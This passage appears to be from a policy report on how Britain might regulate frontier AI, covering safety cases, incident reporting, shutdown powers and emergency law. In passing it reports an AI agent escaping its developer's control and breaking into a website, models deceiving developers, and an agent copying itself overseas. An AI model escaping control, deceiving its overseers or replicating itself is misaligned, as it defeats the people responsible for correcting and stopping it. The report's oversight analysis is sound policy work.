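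#### Evidence before release

At present, a company may release a model unless it decides that the risks are too high. The committee called for evidence of safety before release. British industry already uses a version of this called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular installation is safe enough to operate. Offshore oil companies have had to produce safety cases since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people.

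A safety case rule would matter most when testers run out of time. Currently, if the Institute has four days with a model and finds nothing alarming, the company can go ahead. Under the rule, the company would have to prove that the model was safe, and four days of testing without an alarming finding would be weak evidence of that.

The Institute's directors say nobody knows how to ensure that a general-purpose model always behaves as intended, so no developer could honestly promise this. Any legal standard would have to be more modest, and might require a developer to show that experts had failed to defeat the model's safeguards within a set number of hours, and that the developer could withdraw the model quickly if they later succeeded.

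#### Reporting incidents

Onwurah also asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. No British law specifically requires an AI developer to report that an agent has escaped its control. A company may have to tell the Information Commission within 72 hours if personal data is involved. The cyber bill's planned rules on agents may help, but ministers have not written them yet. A hospital or water company may also know less about an agent's behaviour than its developer does.

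California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer can also count if the deception points to a catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a website and harms nobody might fall outside both categories.

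A British law would have to treat the escape itself as the incident to catch that case. It would also have to give companies a reason to be frank. The law could stop officials from using a report as evidence against a company that filed it promptly, and impose heavy penalties for concealment. The reports should go to the Institute as well as to any regulator, because the Institute can check whether other models behave the same way.

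#### The power to stop

Developers decide whether to release their models, even when they and the Institute agree that a model is dangerous. OpenAI and the Institute both considered GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability critical, but OpenAI alone chose the safeguards for selling it. No public official had to approve those safeguards, though they may have been adequate.

The committee wanted powers to restrict deployment as well as halt it. Restriction will often be more useful. A minister might limit a model to vetted customers or make the developer disconnect its agents from the internet while engineers fixed a fault. In the EU, the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing.

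Parliament would have to decide how much evidence a minister needs before ordering a model's withdrawal. Suspicion is enough to suspend a self-driving taxi, because the main consequence is that some passengers need another way home. Withdrawing a model that thousands of hospitals, banks and software companies use could itself cause serious harm. A sensible rule might allow a short suspension on reasonable suspicion, require stronger evidence for a longer one, and give the company a quick appeal. The order would still apply only in Britain, so the developer could continue to run the model elsewhere, and criminals could use it there to attack British targets.

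#### Releases nobody can reverse

The committee wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, mainly those of open-weight models. A developer could be required to offer a powerful model only through its own computers for the first few months, while outsiders looked for dangers. It would then publish the parameters if nothing serious emerged.

That would slow open research, which benefits from early access to parameters. It would also affect few of the most capable open models, since Chinese companies publish many of them. A British regulator could penalise a British business for using an unapproved model, but the parameters would still be available to anyone who ignored the rule.

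#### Liability

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products that cause death, injury or significant damage to private property, so someone injured by a faulty kettle can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. It is unclear whether the Act covers software supplied over the internet. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as money that an AI agent sends to a fraudster.

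Extending the Act would help some victims and give developers a financial reason to be careful. It would do less about a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed what any company or insurer could pay.

#### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people outside senior management who know that a company has hidden a test result. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, and it makes confidentiality agreements unenforceable if they would prevent such disclosures. Workers who take their concerns outside the company are better protected if they go to an official on an approved list, usually a regulator. Ministers could add the Institute to that list without waiting for an AI bill.

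A worker could still rely on the category of breaking a legal duty only if such a duty exists, and few apply to frontier models. The Act would still generally not protect someone who works for an American laboratory in San Francisco.

### The government's response

The government has two months to reply to a select committee report, so a formal answer to *Guardrails for growth* was not due until mid-January 2027. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, indicated the likely answer in his BBC interview of 6 December, when he rejected a testing law because Britain might lose access to new models. Constantin reported that Reynolds thought having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

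Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Days earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had also said in a speech that testing before release should become the norm. She could have meant an international norm without a British statute, which would be closer to Burnham's plan for the G20.

### Calls for a kill switch

Some peers did not want to wait for a general AI law. In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, who also proposed several other changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, proposed an amendment to it that would have given ministers emergency powers over dangerous AI systems. Ministers could have shut down data centres if national security was under threat, according to IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He called the powers a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway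 system before it damaged critical infrastructure.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, supported similar measures, and so did ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence (TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government's October clause on AI agents allows investigation after an incident but does not include the shutdown power. In November the Commons committee still listed the lack of a power to stop a system among the gaps.

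The case for a shutdown power is that officials would not have time to draft new rules or argue about who was in charge if an agent running in a British data centre started attacking hospitals. A law passed in advance could name the minister who decides and require data centres to practise disconnecting a customer.

Switching off a whole data centre, however, could do more harm than the agent would. One data centre may run services for thousands of organisations, and the government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. A power to isolate only the computers or customers running the agent would be safer if the operator could identify them, but it would not reach copies of the agent abroad.

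Another objection, in IT Pro's headline, is that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology. A minister may hesitate to switch off an American model if public services have no replacement. The power to do so would be more credible if hospitals and water companies could show they can manage without the model.

### What ministers could do under existing law

Ministers already have several broad powers they could use in an emergency without a new Act, although Parliament designed none of them for AI.

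| Law | When ministers could use it | What they could do about AI | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An emergency is happening or about to happen | Make temporary regulations, such as a ban on running a system | Applies only in the UK |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Someone gains control of a company or asset | Block a deal or attach conditions | An ordinary release is not a deal |
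| Intelligence Services Act 1994 | National security, serious crime or economic well-being requires it | Authorise GCHQ to interfere with computers | Gives no power to regulate a developer |

The Civil Contingencies Act is the widest. Under Part 2, an emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by causing deaths or disrupting health services, energy, money or communications. The King makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them if arranging for the King to do so would cause serious delay.

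Ministers can make the regulations only if an emergency has happened or is about to happen, the regulations are necessary to deal with it, and the need is urgent. They must also judge that existing law is too slow or may not be effective enough. The regulations can ban specified activities, or allow officials to take or destroy property. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

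If an AI agent in a data centre near London were disrupting hospitals across the country, these conditions would probably be met. Ministers could order the operator to disconnect it and could allow officials to seize the computers. But lawyers would need at least some hours to prepare the regulations, and the maximum prison sentence for breaking them would be three months. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers chose to rely on other laws.

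The Act is much less useful before anything has gone wrong. Suppose the Institute found that an unreleased model could shut down a regional power grid. If the developer promised to keep the model on its own computers, an emergency would not obviously be "about to occur". The developer might also be in California, where British emergency regulations have no force.

The National Security and Investment Act applies earlier but addresses a different problem, who controls sensitive companies. Ministers can examine a deal that gives someone control of such a company, for instance through more than 25% of its shares. They can freeze the deal while they investigate, then block it or impose conditions. Buyers must notify the government before completing many deals involving British AI companies.

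The Act also covers assets, including software and trade secrets. In July 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could probably also use it to stop a British laboratory from licensing a frontier model's parameters to a buyer they distrusted. It would be hard to justify applying it to a customer who only sends questions to a model over the internet. The Act does not apply if a laboratory builds a dangerous system itself and nobody else acquires it.

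With authorisation from a Secretary of State, GCHQ can interfere with foreign computers, so it might be able to disable an agent that had copied itself to a server overseas. It would first have to find every copy. Hacking into an American company's data centre would be an extraordinary step against an ally, so ministers would almost certainly call Washington first. The US government has shown that it can act quickly, since Anthropic withdrew two models after its June directive.

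### Reaching developers abroad

The committee itself notes that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Reynolds concludes that no country could pass an effective AI law alone. Byrne answers that Britain can control what companies sell in the country, wherever they are based.

Each is right about a different part of the problem. Foreign carmakers, drug companies and banks follow British rules to do business in Britain, and there is no legal reason AI companies could not do the same. If Parliament required testing before a model went on sale in the UK, a company with British customers would have to comply or leave the market. But it could still use the model inside its American offices, where AI that builds AI would be most likely to escape oversight.

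The UK also has less bargaining power than the EU because its market is smaller, with about 69 million people compared with about 450 million. A company would hesitate to leave either market, but it would put up with more inconvenience to stay in the larger one. Developers could meet British requirements more easily if these matched the EU's or California's, since they could reuse much of the same evidence.

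### The risk to early access

Officials fear that creating a regulator could end the Institute's early access to American models, according to the Guardian report that Constantin cites. Companies might share only what the law required, or launch in Britain last to avoid handing over an unfinished model.

The events of September 2026 weaken this argument. Britain had imposed no duty on Anthropic, but the Institute still did not get access to Mythos 5.1, because the White House wanted to control who saw the newest models. Avoiding legislation did not protect the Institute's access, and would not protect it if the White House changed its mind again.

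Parliament could reduce the risk by making compulsion a reserve power. The Institute would continue to arrange tests by agreement, and ministers could issue a legal demand only if a company that sold its models in Britain refused. The law would mainly affect companies that do not already co-operate, and would stop a developer from gaining an advantage over its rivals by skipping the test. It is uncertain whether American companies and officials would accept even that. Reynolds gave no evidence that they would retaliate, but ministers may have heard things in private that they cannot repeat.

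### Delayed releases

Smith argues that slow access to new models is itself a security risk. In October 2026 researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts think 70% of websites use. If British companies get these tools late, attackers elsewhere may find such flaws first.

The best figures on release delays come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a Centre for the Governance of AI study of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 7% were delayed in the UK and 11% in the EU, counting models that were never released there. These rates amount to about 26 releases in the UK and 41 in the EU, a difference of about 15 over eight years.

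*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) attributes most of the regulatory delays to data protection law and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act held models back. However, the study period ended before the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. Britain kept very similar data protection rules after leaving the EU, so some of its delays may come from laws it already has.

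The figures therefore show that regulation can delay models, but not how long a testing requirement would delay them. A count of releases also gives a minor update the same weight as a major new model, although a month without the new model would matter far more to someone defending a network.

Parliament could limit the delay by giving the Institute a fixed period for testing, such as three weeks, after which the company could go ahead unless the Institute had objected. The permit scheme for driverless taxis already treats silence from a local authority as consent. But a short deadline could let a company proceed because evidence was missing, which is the problem that safety cases are supposed to solve. Ministers could allow an extension when early results were alarming.

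### Keeping research separate from regulation

A regulator needs people who can write legal notices and defend them in court. The Institute's researchers joined to study frontier models, often for much less than they could earn in industry, and some would leave if they had to spend their time preparing enforcement cases. Developers would also be less open with a scientist whose notes could become evidence.

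The simplest answer is for the Institute to test models and publish research, while a regulator or minister decides what the companies have to do. British aviation divides the work in a similar way, with the Air Accidents Investigation Branch finding out why aircraft crash and the Civil Aviation Authority regulating airlines. Like the inspectors of automated vehicle incidents, the Branch's investigators do not assign blame.

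*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, also proposes a flexible regulator that would apply broad principles to the most advanced AI development. Principles would go out of date more slowly than detailed rules, but the regulator would need more expertise to apply them, because it would have to judge each case instead of checking a list.

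That makes the staff shortage harder to avoid. The regulator could not challenge a developer's scientists without technical experts of its own, and to hire them it would have to compete with the Institute for the same people. A statutory body might be able to pay them more, though. The Financial Conduct Authority raises its money from the firms it regulates and sets its own salaries, whereas the Institute caps pay at £145,000 for most staff.

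Separation also works only if the law limits what the Institute shares with the regulator. Developers would treat the Institute as part of the regulator if it shared every result, but the regulator would need some results to know when to act. The Institute could keep most of its findings confidential and report a model only when the model crossed a danger threshold set in advance. Parliament would therefore have to define unacceptable harm, the first gap on the committee's list, before it could give anyone a workable power to stop a model.
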